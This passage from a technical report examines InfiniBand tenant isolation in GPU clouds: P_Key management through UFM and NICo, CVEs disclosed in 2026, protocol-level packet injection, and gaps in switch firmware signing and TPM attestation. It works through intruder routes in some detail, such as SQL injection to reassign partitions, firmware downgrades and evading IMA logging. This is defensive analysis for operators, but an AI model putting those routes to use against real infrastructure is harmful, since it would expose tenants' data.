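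NICo also supports only one InfiniBand fabric, according to the runbook. Operators can't safely shrink the pool of P_Keys while tenants are using it. The guide says that operators can enlarge the pool at a restart, but the runbook says that nobody can change it after setup. The runbook's sample pool has 2,048 keys, and an operator who expects to need more partitions than that should start with a larger pool. Some UFM failures appear in NICo's log only as a generic error, and tenants can't test whether NICo can reach UFM.

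### Checks on the fabric itself

NVIDIA's *RAMP Plugin PKeys REST API* describes a UFM add-on that, unlike NICo, queries the devices to find which GUIDs actually have each P_Key. It compares them with a list of expected members and reports which are "missing" and which are "wrong", presumably meaning ports that have the key but shouldn't.

The source of the list determines which problems the comparison can detect. If the operator doesn't supply a list, the plugin takes it from UFM. It can then detect that the SM failed to write a key into a device, but not that someone added C to A's partition in UFM, because C would be on the list. If the operator supplies a list from a separate system, such as the control plane's database, the plugin can detect both.

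The operator still has to trust UFM, which runs the plugin, and the firmware of the devices that answer it.

At first, operators could not use this check if they gave each port its own M_Key, as NVIDIA recommends, because the plugin could not then query the fabric. NVIDIA's *RAMP Plugin* lists the problem as fixed in version 1.0.1-5. The plugin still doesn't support virtual GUIDs, so an operator who rents out virtual machines needs another way to check those machines' partitions.

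### Other tools for cloud operators

Some companies that sell management software to GPU clouds also describe how their products handle InfiniBand. Netris' *NVIDIA UFM (InfiniBand) Integration* documents a controller that creates P_Keys and assigns GUIDs through UFM. The operator must first set UFM to limited membership. Armada advertises a portal where a cloud's administrators can see each tenant's P_Key and confirm that a server's ports have the right one. These product descriptions show what a cloud could do with the software, whereas Oracle reports how it runs its own service.

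Armada also promises "Guaranteed Tenant Isolation", which is too strong for P_Key assignment without M_Keys and a defense against copied GUIDs.

Human approval is another possible safeguard. NVIDIA documents a workflow that keeps partition membership in Nautobot, a database of network equipment. Before changing anything, the workflow lists the members it will add and remove. If there are any removals, an operator must approve the whole list, but additions alone go ahead automatically. This protects tenants from being disconnected by mistake, but additions are the greater danger to confidentiality. A change that only added D to the partition of A and B would go through without human approval, unless someone had reviewed the request earlier.

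## What have tests and vulnerability reports found?

The right settings offer little protection if an attacker can break into the software that applies them. In August and September 2026, NVIDIA disclosed five flaws in UFM, one in the operating system of its InfiniBand switches and 14 in NICo. Independent researchers have mostly studied the InfiniBand protocol and the servers that use it instead, and their published work is older.

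Where a flaw lies determines who can fix it. Operators can correct a bad setting on their own, and NVIDIA can fix a flaw in its management software with an update. A flaw in the InfiniBand standard affects every manufacturer's devices, and operators may have to wait for new firmware or hardware to fix it.

### Five flaws in UFM

NVIDIA disclosed the UFM flaws on August 25, 2026. Each has a number in CVE, the public catalog of security flaws, and a severity score from 0 to 10.

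| Flaw | Part of UFM | Access the attacker needs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-24170 | Web interface | Unclear: an ordinary account, or none | 8.8 |
| CVE-2026-24169 | Plugin management | An ordinary account | 8.0 |
| CVE-2026-24168 | Interface to ibdiagnet | An administrator's account | 6.8 |
| CVE-2026-24167 | User management | An administrator's account | 6.8 |
| CVE-2026-24166 | Session management | Access to the server itself | 5.1 |

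NVIDIA's description of the most serious flaw, quoted in *NVIDIA Releases Security Fixes for UFM Enterprise and DGX Spark* (Do Son, 2026), says that "an authenticated user" who sends crafted web requests may then be able to run code and gain higher privileges. But NVIDIA scored the flaw as one that an attacker can exploit without an account, as the breakdown in OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-24170* (2026) shows.

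The arithmetic makes the contradiction clear. The scoring system, CVSS, adds a number for the damage to a number for the ease of the attack, and rounds up to one decimal place. The damage here is the maximum for this kind of flaw, 5.87. The ease is a constant multiplied by factors for a nearby network, low complexity, no account and no action by a victim:

8.22 × 0.62 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 2.84

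The sum is 8.71, which rounds up to 8.8. If the attacker needed an ordinary account, the first 0.85 would become 0.62, and the score would be 8.0. NVIDIA gave that score to CVE-2026-24169, which does require an account, so the company evidently considers logins when it scores flaws. Either the description or the score of CVE-2026-24170 is probably wrong. Until NVIDIA clarifies which, an operator should assume that no account is needed.

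An attacker who can run code on the UFM server may gain the subnet manager's (SM's) powers over routes, partitions and keys. But the attacker must first reach the web interface. The "nearby network" in the score is probably the operator's management network, which tenants should not be able to access. However, Internet Protocol traffic can also run over InfiniBand, and tenants share the default partition with the SM's server. If UFM's web server accepts connections over InfiniBand, a tenant might reach it directly. Operators can prevent this by letting the web server listen only on the management network.

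The flaw affects UFM's general release and its long-term versions for 2023, 2024 and 2025, so it has probably existed for some years. NVIDIA's security profiles do not remove it, since they change settings rather than code. Continuous Security Verification, which reads configuration files, would not find it either. A fabric with every recommended key turned on could pass the check and still run a UFM server that an attacker can take over.

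### What the other UFM flaws add

CVE-2026-24169 lets an attacker inject code through the interface that manages UFM's plugins. According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-24169* (2026), an account with few privileges is probably enough. Many organizations give such accounts to people who only need to monitor the network, so one stolen password could lead to control of the fabric.

The two flaws that require an administrator's account let an attacker run operating-system commands on the server by adding them to a request. An administrator can already change partitions and routes, but these flaws also expose the server's operating system. stack.watch's *NVIDIA UFM Enterprise API command injection (CVE-2026-24167)* (2026) describes one in the component that manages users. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-24168* (2026) describes the other, in UFM's interface to the diagnostic tool ibdiagnet.

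These flaws can give an intruder with a stolen UFM password control of the server that UFM runs on. The password alone would limit the intruder to the normal interface, which may record each change. By running commands on the server, the intruder might copy the files that hold the M_Keys, alter the logs or leave a way back in that still works after the operator changes the password. The flaws are therefore most dangerous where the administrator's password is weak or still the default.

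CVE-2026-24166 is a vulnerability caused by a cryptographic key that NVIDIA hard-coded into UFM's session management, which keeps users logged in. This key is separate from the M_Keys, so replacing those, even daily, does not change it. If every copy of UFM contains the same key, an attacker could extract it from one installation and use it against another. However, the attack is complex and requires access to the target server itself, according to stack.watch's *NVIDIA UFM Enterprise Hard-Coded Key in Session Mgmt Exposes Privileges* (2026).

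The flaw directly lets an attacker read information. NVIDIA also mentions a gain in privileges, perhaps because the information could help someone take over an administrator's session. The score doesn't count any ability to change data, so the flaw is more useful to someone who already has some access to the server than to someone trying to get in.

As of late August 2026, nobody had confirmed an attack using any of the five, and no exploit code was public, according to Do Son. According to OpenCVE, CVE-2026-24170 is not in the US government's catalog of exploited flaws, and its estimated chance of exploitation is under 1 percent. For CVE-2026-24168, the estimate is 2.8 percent. These estimates come from a statistical model and are best for deciding which of many flaws to fix first. They are weak evidence about whether an intruder who wants one particular AI company's data would use these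 flaws, because such an attack might never become public.

### Earlier flaws in UFM

An earlier UFM flaw, from 2024, let an attacker bypass authentication by sending a malformed request to the Ethernet management interface, according to NVD's *CVE-2024-0130 Detail*. Exploiting it could lead to higher privileges, altered data and denial of service. The flaw also affected the UFM appliance and UFM CyberAI, a related product that analyzes the network. NVIDIA lists the fix among ordinary bug fixes and describes it only as a "security issue".

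NVIDIA also fixed cross-site scripting flaws found in UFM 6.18.2. In a typical attack, an administrator opens a crafted link, and their browser runs the attacker's code as if it came from UFM. A separate management network may not prevent this, because the administrator's browser already has access to that network.

These are all flaws in a management application, and exploiting them requires no knowledge of InfiniBand. An ordinary web security tester could find similar ones. As with any important web application, an operator can reduce the risk by installing updates quickly and restricting who can reach the console.

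### The flaw in the switches' operating system

NVIDIA's newer switches run an operating system called NVOS. Administrators log in through SSH, a standard program for encrypted remote access. They can choose a mode called PKA-only, which is apparently meant to accept only cryptographic keys, not passwords.

On August 18, 2026, NVIDIA disclosed that an administrator using this mode could accidentally enable another way to log in. NVD's *CVE-2026-24185 Detail* (2026) adds that this could lead to unauthorized access if the operator hadn't replaced the default password, so the second login method presumably uses a password. An attacker would also need to know that password and be able to connect to the switch's management interface.

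The flaw is partly a configuration problem, since an operator who had replaced the password would be much safer. NVIDIA still had a fault to fix, because an administrator who allows only key-based login can reasonably expect passwords to stop working. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24185* (2026) reports a score of 7.1 and lists the attack as complex.

AhnLab's *NVIDIA (Triton Inference Server) Product Security Update Recommendation for August 2026* (2026) lists two corrected versions of NVOS, 25.0.2.6077 for InfiniBand XDR switches and 25.0.2.4438 for GB300 systems. XDR is the 800 Gb/s generation of InfiniBand, so the flaw affects current equipment. The GB300 version is probably for those systems' NVLink switches, which are on a separate network from the InfiniBand fabric. An operator would have to update both.

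In the four-server fabric, an intruder with full administrator rights on Leaf 1 could disconnect A and C, the two servers attached to it. To read A's gradients, the intruder would probably need altered firmware, which would have to get past the signature checks.

INCIBE's *CVE-2025-33180* (2026), a February notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes an earlier flaw in switches running NVOS. A user with few privileges could inject a command through NVUE, the interface for configuring NVOS, and could gain higher privileges as a result. The flaw has a severity score of 8.0. It also affected Cumulus Linux, NVIDIA's operating system for Ethernet switches.

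NVIDIA's September 2025 updates, listed in the UAE Cyber Security Council's *Security Updates* (2025), dealt with another NVOS problem. The system had written hashes of users' passwords into its logs. Anyone who received the logs, such as a support engineer, could have guessed likely passwords, hashed each one and looked for a match.

NVIDIA found the August 2026 flaw itself, according to Security NEXT's *NVIDIAのネットワークOSに複数の脆弱性* (2026), a Japanese news report. This is a good sign about the company's internal testing. NVD has no information on whether anyone had exploited the flaw.

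### Fourteen flaws in NICo

A flaw in NICo, the software that assigns bare-metal servers to tenants and controls their partitions through UFM, received the highest severity score of the year. NVIDIA disclosed 14 flaws in NICo on September 22, 2026, affecting all versions up to 1.9, according to Security NEXT's *「NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller」に複数の脆弱性* (2026). One is rated critical, five high and eight medium. NVIDIA fixed them in version 2.0.

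The critical flaw, CVE-2026-65113, is that NVIDIA had written login credentials into the software, so an operator could not protect them by choosing a good password. It scores 9.8, which normally means that an attacker can succeed over the network without an account or any help from a user.

The other flaws include a function that should have required a login but didn't (CVE-2026-65114), faulty authentication (CVE-2026-65121) and faulty checking of the certificates that programs use to confirm they are connected to the right server. Another flaw (CVE-2026-65128) allows SQL injection, in which an attacker hides database commands in an ordinary request.

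SQL injection is especially worrying in NICo because its database is the authoritative record of which partition each port belongs to. If an attacker could use one of these flaws to assign C to the partition of A and B in the database, NICo's fabric monitor would find that UFM didn't match and would add C to the partition there too. If an administrator removed C from the partition in UFM, the monitor would add it again, normally within about a minute.

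The monitor protects tenants from an intruder in UFM, but here it would help the attacker. NVIDIA's checklist for operators would not reveal the problem, because NICo's data would match UFM's. An operator would need to compare the database with a separate record, such as the customers' orders.

It is unclear whether an attacker could do this, because the public descriptions don't identify which database commands the attacker can run or which function didn't require a login. NICo also manages bare-metal servers throughout their use, so an intruder might have easier ways to reach a tenant's data than through the fabric.

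Tenants may also have more direct access to NICo than to UFM, because they ask NICo to create partitions and choose one for each port. A hostile tenant could therefore reach a flaw in the part that handles those requests. Operators still running version 1.9 or older should treat the update as urgent, even though Security NEXT reports no attacks.

### Flaws in adapters and in the subnet manager

A flaw in an adapter is more useful to a bare-metal tenant than a flaw in UFM, because the tenant already fully controls the server that contains the adapter. The September 2025 updates covered one such flaw in NVIDIA's ConnectX adapters, which let someone with local access change an adapter's configuration without proper authorization.

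A bare-metal tenant has that access. The GUID and the SMP firewall, which keeps a tenant from sending commands to switches, are both adapter settings. If the flaw let a tenant change either, it would have weakened the separation between tenants. NVIDIA hasn't published which settings an attacker could reach, so this remains a possibility.

AhnLab's *Security Update Advisory for NVIDIA (Networking Bluefield ConnectX) Products* (2026) records that NVIDIA released more updates on July 28, 2026, for ConnectX and for BlueField, its network cards with their own processors. Updating adapters in a bare-metal cloud can be slow. If the operator has locked the adapters with Secure Host, tenants cannot install new firmware themselves. The operator may have to wait until a tenant gives up the server or agrees to an interruption, which can take months if the tenant is partway through a long training run.

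A bug in OpenSM could make the SM freeze while processing reports of certain key violations. A device can send these reports when it receives a packet with the wrong VS_Key, CC_Key or N2N_Key. NVIDIA describes the bug in the notes for UFM 6.23.11 as a "hang due to race", meaning that it appears only when two events happen in a particular order.

NVIDIA lists the freeze as an ordinary bug, and there is no sign that anyone caused one on purpose, but it could have had security consequences. The SMP firewall doesn't block these kinds of management packet, so a tenant might have been able to provoke the reports by sending a switch the wrong key. A frozen SM can't respond to further reports, so a short lease period could run out before a standby took over.

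This flaw is in OpenSM's implementation. The standard's keys, reports and leases depend on the SM continuing to respond, and OpenSM sometimes stopped responding. Another manufacturer's SM might not have the bug, and NVIDIA could fix it without changing any adapter or switch.

### Flaws in the protocol

Some weaknesses come from the InfiniBand standard and affect devices that follow it correctly. The best-documented recent example is in *NeVerMore* (2022), by Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues. They showed that a user without administrator rights could inject packets into a connection that another program had opened through the same adapter.

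The attack works because each packet on an ordinary InfiniBand connection carries the number of the receiving queue pair but not that of the sending one. The receiver can identify the server that sent the packet, but not the program on that server. An attacker on that server who knows the receiver's queue pair number and uses a suitable sequence number can therefore send a packet that appears to belong to the victim's connection.

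The researchers then used the injected packets to gain unauthorized access to data stored through NVMe over Fabrics, a protocol that lets servers use solid-state drives elsewhere on the network. In total, they implemented four attacks on RDMA and seven on the storage protocol, and confirmed them on the protocol's two most popular implementations, one of which is part of the Linux kernel.

This attack is less serious for a tenant who rents whole servers, since no other customer can run programs on them. It matters more on a university supercomputer or any other machine that several users share. It could also help an intruder who has broken into one unprivileged program on a tenant's server to reach the storage that another program uses.

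In Release 1.8 of its standard, the InfiniBand Trade Association added a check on queue pair settings that makes it harder for one program to interfere with another's connection. Manufacturers have to implement the check, and adding it to the standard doesn't change equipment already in use.

The GUID copying that Warren described in 2012 also exploits a gap in the protocol, because the standard gives the subnet manager no cryptographic way to check a GUID.

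### Few public tests of current switches

Independent researchers have published very little on the switches that AI clusters use today. Schmitt and colleagues, Warren, and a University of Memphis group that combined code analysis with penetration tests all did their work before NVIDIA sold Quantum-2 switches. In 2019, Schmitt and colleagues found that nobody had studied InfiniBand's security thoroughly, so they tried several basic attacks and proposed a method for assessing InfiniBand networks. *NeVerMore* is newer, but its attacks target the servers at the ends of a connection and don't require any flaw in a switch.

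The likely reason is cost, since testing a fabric requires expensive switches and adapters, while a researcher can test a web application on an ordinary computer. Cloud companies have the equipment, but Oracle, for one, has not published its test results for each device.

Nearly all the flaws disclosed in 2025 and 2026 are in software that administrators use, such as web interfaces and login programs. The forwarding hardware and its firmware offer an attacker fewer ways in and may be more secure, but the lack of reported flaws is weak evidence of this because few outsiders have tested them. In a useful independent test, a researcher with root access to one server on a Quantum-2 or Quantum-X800 fabric, with NVIDIA's strictest profile turned on, would try to reach another tenant's partition and publish the result.

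## How is switch firmware signed, checked at boot and attested?

To copy or alter a tenant's gradients inside a switch, an intruder would probably have to replace the firmware of the chip that forwards packets. NVIDIA signs this firmware, and its Quantum-2 switches can reject a file without a valid signature. Newer InfiniBand switches can also give an outside verifier a signed record of how their operating system started, but this record doesn't appear to cover the forwarding chip. NVIDIA's public documents describe signed reports on chip firmware for its NVLink switches, but they don't describe any InfiniBand switch chip that signs a report on its own firmware.

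### The programs inside a switch

Besides the forwarding chip, many InfiniBand switches contain a small computer called the management processor, which runs an operating system (NVOS on NVIDIA's newest switches) and lets administrators log in. NVIDIA's *Upgrading System Firmware* describes how to update several other programs separately from NVOS, including the firmware in the optical transceivers that plug into the ports.

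| Program | What it does | Documented signature check | Return to an older version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch-chip firmware | Runs the forwarding chip | Quantum-2 supports secure updates and secure boot | No limit documented |
| Boot code (UEFI, often called BIOS) | Starts the management processor | None | No limit documented |
| Boot loaders and kernel | Start the operating system | At every start, if Secure Boot is on | Older signed versions probably pass |
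| Operating system image | Provides the administrators' commands | During installation, if Secure Boot is on | Probably possible |
| Programmable logic (CPLD) | Handles basic functions of the circuit board | None | No limit documented |
| Transceiver firmware | Runs the optical modules | None | No limit documented |

"None" means that NVIDIA's public instructions don't mention a check, though the switch may still do one. But the instructions list the error messages for a failed update of the boot code or the programmable logic, and these cover missing and corrupted files, not invalid signatures or forbidden versions. NVIDIA says the boot code can also come with an MD5 sum, but like the checksums in InfiniBand packets, this doesn't protect against deliberate changes.

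Many servers also have a board management controller (BMC), a small, separate computer for remote administration. NVIDIA documents one in its NVLink switches, but its list of updatable parts for InfiniBand switches doesn't include one.

### Switches with and without their own management

Quantum-2 switches come in two kinds. The QM9700 and QM9701 have a management processor running MLNX-OS, an older NVIDIA operating system, and can run a subnet manager (SM), according to NVIDIA's *QM97XX 1U NDR 400Gbps InfiniBand Switch Systems User Manual*. The QM9790 has no network port or console for administrators. Operators manage it remotely and update its firmware with a separate tool, according to NVIDIA's *Firmware Downloads*.

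The QM9790 has no login page or operating system for an intruder to attack, but it apparently also lacks anything that could produce a signed record of how it started.

All four Quantum-X800 models have management ports, according to NVIDIA, and the NVOS manual refers to their hardware.

| Switch | Management | Signed boot reports |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum-2 QM9790 | From another machine | None documented |
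| Quantum-2 QM9700 and QM9701 | Own processor, normally with MLNX-OS | Unclear; documented only for NVOS |
| Quantum-X800 Q3200, Q3400, Q3401 and Q3450 | Own processor with NVOS | Documented |

The middle row is unclear because the NVOS instructions for firmware updates include sample output from an MQM9700, which is a Quantum-2 switch. So at least some Quantum-2 switches can probably run NVOS, but this doesn't show that they contain the security chip needed for signed reports. An operator who wants signed reports from Quantum-2 switches should ask NVIDIA about the exact model before buying.

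### How a switch chip accepts new firmware

NVIDIA says it added "Secure Firmware" and "Secure Firmware Boot" to Quantum-2 switches in firmware version 31.2010.1310, but the release notes don't explain either term. Quantum-2 probably checks new firmware files much as NVIDIA's secure adapters do, since the same NVIDIA tools can update both.

Someone with physical access might bypass the update check by writing altered firmware directly to the switch's flash memory. Secure boot is meant to catch this at the next start. It also helps if an intruder exploits a flaw in the running firmware, because the compromised firmware could otherwise accept any later update file.

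NVIDIA also documents a way for customers to add their own public keys to adapter firmware and sign files themselves, so a valid signature on such an adapter could come from the customer instead of NVIDIA. It is unclear whether any switch supports this. If one did, a tenant would need to know whose key had signed the switch's firmware, since the operator might be the signer.

The Quantum-2 release that added secure firmware also added support for a "Remote Debug Token". On adapters, a customer-support token helps diagnose faults by unlocking functions that secure firmware normally blocks, including writing to some of the chip's internal registers. Someone with a valid token for a switch might be able to change how its chip behaves without installing new firmware, so signature checks wouldn't detect the change.

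Altered firmware might also be able to use a packet-copying function already built into the switch. NVIDIA's support staff ruled out port mirroring on InfiniBand switches, but the Quantum-2 release notes list support for "mirroring of congested packets" to UFM since version 31.2010.6064. The chip can evidently send copies of some packets to another machine. The notes don't specify whether the copies include the packets' data, or whether an administrator can select whose packets the switch copies. Until NVIDIA clarifies this, it is safer to allow for the possibility that a Quantum-2 chip can copy a tenant's traffic.

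### Old versions and flaws in signed code

A valid signature shows who released a file, but the file can still have flaws. NVIDIA (2026) says it provides bug fixes and security patches for one line of Quantum-2 firmware for up to three years. Each security patch fixes a flaw in an earlier release that NVIDIA had also signed.

Firmware protections sometimes have flaws themselves. Vulners' *CVE 2022 42275* describes a bug in the board controller of NVIDIA's DGX servers. The bug let a program on the server bypass secure boot by writing to the flash memory that holds the boot code. It was in firmware NVIDIA had released, so checking the signature on the controller's firmware would not have prevented the attack.

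An attacker may therefore want to install an old firmware version. NVIDIA's secure adapters guard against this with a list of up to 32 forbidden versions, according to the company's *Generating Firmware Secure and NV LifeCycle Configurations Files*. The sample settings also have a field for the lowest version allowed, which takes less upkeep because one number can exclude all earlier releases. Quantum-2 switches may have the same protections, but the public documents don't confirm it.

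NVOS normally installs the switch-chip firmware that comes with the operating system. An administrator can install a different firmware file instead, and the instructions don't require that file to be newer.

The operating system also seems to allow older versions. NVIDIA's *Installing a New NVOS Image* shows a switch with two NVOS images on its disk, one older than the other, and the NVOS manual for NVLink switches has a chapter called *Upgrading/Downgrading NVOS Image* (NVIDIA, 2025). Operators need to be able to return to an older version because a new release may cause faults, but an intruder with administrator rights may be able to downgrade the switch too.

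Suppose Leaf 1 runs NVOS 25.02.5030. NVIDIA fixed the August 2026 login flaw in 25.02.6077, so Leaf 1 probably still has the flaw, even if every file on it has a valid signature. Whoever checks the switch therefore has to decide which releases are acceptable.

### Installing the operating system

A switch that has no operating system image runs only ONIE, a small open-source program that finds and installs one. ONIE can query a server on the management network for the image's location. It can also request files with standard names from each of its network neighbors in turn. Automatic discovery saves work in a large data center, but an attacker on the management network could supply a false image.

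NVIDIA's version of ONIE checks the image's signature only in version 5.3.0008 or later, and only when Secure Boot is enabled in the switch's BIOS. NVIDIA's sample output from ordinary installations shows only a checksum test, which an attacker's image could pass. With Secure Boot on, updates to ONIE must also be signed. NVIDIA signs ONIE under its own certificate, so the UEFI boot code can check the installer before running it.

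When Secure Boot is on, ONIE requires a password to log in, but the default is "root". Operators should change it, because an intruder who logged in might erase the switch or install an older signed image.

### The NVOS boot chain and its registers

NVOS switches have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that stores keys and records measurements. The measurements go into platform configuration registers (PCRs). Software cannot simply write a value into a PCR. It can only extend the register, which means that the TPM combines the old value with the new measurement and stores the hash of both:

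PCR_new = Hash(PCR_old || measurement)

The symbol || means that the TPM puts the two values one after the other. A register can therefore record any number of measurements in one value, which depends on every measurement and on their order. According to NVIDIA's *TPM*, NVOS uses the hash function SHA-384 and records the boot process in three registers:

| Register | What it records | What makes the measurement |
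|---|---|---|
| PCR 0 | The UEFI platform firmware | The UEFI firmware, at power-on |
| PCR 4 | The boot loaders Shim and GRUB, then the kernel | Each program measures the next |
| PCR 7 | The Secure Boot policy, including its certificates | The UEFI firmware and Shim |

When the switch starts, the UEFI firmware measures itself and then Shim. Shim measures GRUB, and GRUB measures the kernel. If Secure Boot is on, the switch also checks the signatures of the boot loader, kernel and kernel modules.

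As a simplified example of how PCR 4 works, suppose that extending the register means multiplying its value by 7, adding the measurement and keeping the remainder after division by 101, instead of using SHA-384. The register starts at 0, and the measurements are 12 for Shim, 30 for GRUB and 5 for the kernel.

- After Shim: 0 × 7 + 12 = 12
- After GRUB: 12 × 7 + 30 = 114, which leaves 13
- After the kernel: 13 × 7 + 5 = 96

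If someone replaces GRUB with a version whose measurement is 31, the register holds 14 after GRUB and 2 after the kernel. A verifier who expects 96 will notice the change. With this simple formula, the attacker could cancel out the change by finding a kernel whose measurement is 99, but nobody knows a practical way to do that with SHA-384.

The UEFI firmware measures itself into PCR 0, so altered firmware could record the hash of the genuine version. Some computers avoid this by having separate hardware measure the firmware first. NVIDIA's NVLink switch tray has such hardware, but the NVOS manual for InfiniBand switches doesn't mention any.

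### Reference values for the registers

A verifier can use a register only if it knows what value to expect. NVIDIA's *TPM Measurements* (2025), written for the NVLink switch tray, lists the registers for which NVIDIA supplies reference values. They include PCR 0 and PCR 7, but not PCRs 1 through 6.

The right value in PCR 7 shows that the switch used the expected Secure Boot policy. If the UEFI firmware worked correctly, the boot loaders and kernel must have had acceptable signatures. But PCR 7 doesn't identify their versions, so an old kernel with a known flaw could pass.

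An operator can work around this by starting a switch with a known-good release, recording its PCR 4 value and comparing other switches' values with it. This should work if all the switches have the same boot loaders and kernel. The operator has to record a new value after each update that changes a boot loader or the kernel.

PCR 7 can show that someone has turned off Secure Boot. Suppose an intruder does this in Leaf 1's BIOS settings to install an unsigned operating system. The switch will no longer block the unsigned software, but its PCR 7 value will differ from the reference, so an operator who compares the two can catch the change at the next check.

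### Programs that run after startup

The three boot registers don't record programs that start after boot. An intruder could log in to Leaf 1 once it had started and run a malicious program without changing the registers.

NVOS includes the Linux kernel's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA). According to NVIDIA, it hashes programs when they run, shared libraries when programs load them, and kernel modules before they load. It also measures firmware files before they go onto network cards. The kernel writes each measurement to a log and extends PCR 10 with it.

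If the intruder runs the malicious program on Leaf 1 and then deletes it, the kernel will already have measured it. If the intruder also removes the program's entry from the log sent to the verifier, the remaining entries will no longer produce the value in PCR 10.

NVIDIA describes three comparisons that a verifier has to make:

1. The verifier hashes NVIDIA's list of authorized files and compares the result with the value in a signed file called a CoRIM, which comes with the NVOS release. This shows that nobody has replaced the list.
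2. It recalculates PCR 10 from the log and compares it with the value that the TPM signed. This shows whether the log is complete and unaltered.
3. It looks up each log entry in the list of authorized files, which reveals any unexpected program.

The log's first entry also contains a combined hash of the earlier registers, which links the measurements made after startup to the boot process.

IMA is off by default, and turning it on requires restarting the switch. NVOS doesn't include a verifier, so the operator has to build one. NVOS uses IMA only to record programs. Linux can also use it to block unauthorized ones, but NVIDIA left this off to avoid slowing the switch. An intruder's program would therefore still run, and the operator would learn about it only at the next check.

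IMA also wouldn't detect an intruder who used only authorized programs. Someone who logged in with a stolen password and changed settings through the normal commands would leave no unknown program in the log. IMA doesn't normally record changes that an attacker makes in memory to a running program. An attacker who took over the kernel could stop IMA from recording anything further, because the TPM stores only the measurements that software sends it. The earlier measurements would remain in PCR 10.

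### Requesting a report from an InfiniBand switch

A verifier gets the registers in a quote, a report that the TPM signs with a private key. According to NVIDIA's *TPM Commands*, someone logged in to the switch requests the quote and provides a random number (a nonce) of up to 512 bits. The quote covers only the registers listed in the command, so a complete check needs to list PCRs 0, 4, 7 and, if IMA is on, 10.

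NVIDIA's manual gives the permitted register numbers as 1 to 30, which would exclude PCR 0. This is probably a mistake, because TPMs normally number their registers from 0 to 23. An operator can check by requesting PCR 0 from a switch.

A quote covers only what the TPM has recorded by the time the quote is made. If an intruder runs a program a minute later, only a new quote could show it. The boot registers normally stay the same until the next restart, but an operator who uses IMA needs to request quotes regularly.

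### One report from an NVLink switch tray

NVIDIA's most complete public example of switch attestation is the switch tray in its GB200 systems. It shows one way to attest a switch chip's firmware, but it is an NVLink switch, not an InfiniBand one, so its reports are not evidence about the InfiniBand fabric.

According to NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View*, different parts of the tray sign different measurements:

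| Part that signs | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Root of trust for the board controller | The controller's firmware |
| Root of trust for the programmable logic | The logic's configuration file |
| Root of trust for the management processor | The UEFI boot code |
| Root of trust for each NVLink switch chip | The switch chip's firmware |
| TPM | The NVOS boot loaders and some UEFI settings |

The first four are external roots of trust, separate components dedicated to these checks. Each protected part has two copies of its firmware in flash memory, and the root of trust measures both, so the report changes if an attacker alters the unused copy to switch to it later. The root of trust also reports on its own firmware.

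The external roots of trust use SPDM, a standard protocol for getting signed measurements from a device. A check of one switch chip's firmware goes as follows:

1. The verifier generates a fresh 256-bit nonce. It logs in to the tray's board controller and requests all the measurements for that switch chip.
2. The board controller forwards the request to the chip's root of trust. The answer takes some time, so the verifier checks back until it is ready.
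3. The root of trust signs the measurements together with the nonce. It uses a private key that never leaves it.
4. The verifier collects the signed report and the certificates for the key. Each certificate vouches for the next, starting from an NVIDIA certificate authority.
5. The verifier checks the certificates, the signature and the nonce. If they are all valid, the report is new and comes from a component that NVIDIA certified.
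6. The verifier compares the measurements with NVIDIA's reference values for a release that it considers acceptable.

The board controller only passes the report along. If an intruder in the controller changed a measurement, the signature would become invalid. The intruder could withhold the report, but the verifier would notice.

The nonce is optional when the verifier uses the NVOS interface instead of the board controller's. If the verifier omits it, the board controller generates one, and the verifier can't be sure the report is new because an intruder could return an old report with its old nonce. A careful verifier therefore always supplies its own nonce.

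The board controller can't deliver reports from the TPM, so the verifier has to get them through NVOS. NVIDIA installs the TPM's signing key before delivery. NVIDIA's *TPM Certificates* describes a certificate chain from NVIDIA's root authority through a TPM authority to an authority for the factory that certifies the devices. A verifier that relies on this chain trusts NVIDIA and its factories to certify only genuine keys.

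A full check of the tray combines both kinds of report. The TPM measures the operating system's boot loaders, while a separate root of trust measures the UEFI code that runs before them. This avoids relying on firmware to measure itself, although the verifier still has to trust the root of trust.

### What a newer NVLink chip reports

NVIDIA's NVLink6 switch chip can sign measurements itself. Its report contains more than the firmware hash that the GB200 tray provides for its switch chips. According to NVIDIA's *NVLink6 ASIC Measurements*, it includes:

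- hashes of the firmware, the hardware configuration and several firmware configurations
- the firmware's version numbers and security version numbers
- whether anyone is using a debug token or has used one since the last reset

Manufacturers typically raise a security version number when they fix a serious flaw. A verifier can then reject every release below a certain number without keeping a list of bad hashes.

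If someone uses a debug token to unlock an NVLink6 chip, changes its behavior and then stops using the token, the firmware hash might still be correct. But the reference value for the debug-token entry requires every bit to be clear, so the report won't match until someone resets the chip. A similar entry would be valuable on Quantum-2 switches, which also support debug tokens.

Even this detailed report has no entry for the tables that determine where the chip sends data. It does include hashes of configurations built into the firmware, and a verifier could mistake these for evidence about the routes.

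### Do InfiniBand switch chips sign their own measurements?

NVIDIA's public documents give no sign that any InfiniBand switch supports attestation. *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, in version 5.0, lists the NVLink6 switch chip, three generations of ConnectX adapters and the BlueField-3 network card. It doesn't list the InfiniBand switch chips Quantum-2 and Quantum-3 (used in Quantum-X800 switches). The version 6.0 list, in NVIDIA's *SPDM over MCTP DSP0275 1.0*, adds external roots of trust but no InfiniBand switch chips.

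The operating system manuals show the same difference. The attestation chapter for InfiniBand switches, NVIDIA's *Attestation* (2026), covers only the TPM. The chapter for NVLink switches, also called NVIDIA's *Attestation* (2026), covers both SPDM and the TPM. NVIDIA's service provides reference values for ConnectX adapters and BlueField-3, but not for any switch, according to NVIDIA's *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM)*.

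NVIDIA could have an undocumented attestation interface for its InfiniBand switch chips, or share one only with large customers. But it documents attestation for so many other products that an ordinary operator should assume these chips don't support it.

An operator can still read the firmware version that a switch displays, which is enough to find a switch that missed an update. It is weak evidence that an attacker hasn't altered the firmware, because altered firmware could report any version number.

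This leaves a large gap in the evidence from a Quantum-X800 switch. If an attacker installed altered firmware in Leaf 1's forwarding chip but left NVOS unchanged, the firmware could copy A's gradients, within the limits of the chip. The TPM could still sign the correct values for the boot code, the kernel and every program measured by IMA, because the documented measurements cover the management processor.

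IMA measures some firmware, but NVIDIA describes this only for files loaded onto network cards. Even if IMA also recorded the tool an intruder used to install the altered firmware, that tool might be a normal part of NVOS and therefore on the authorized list.

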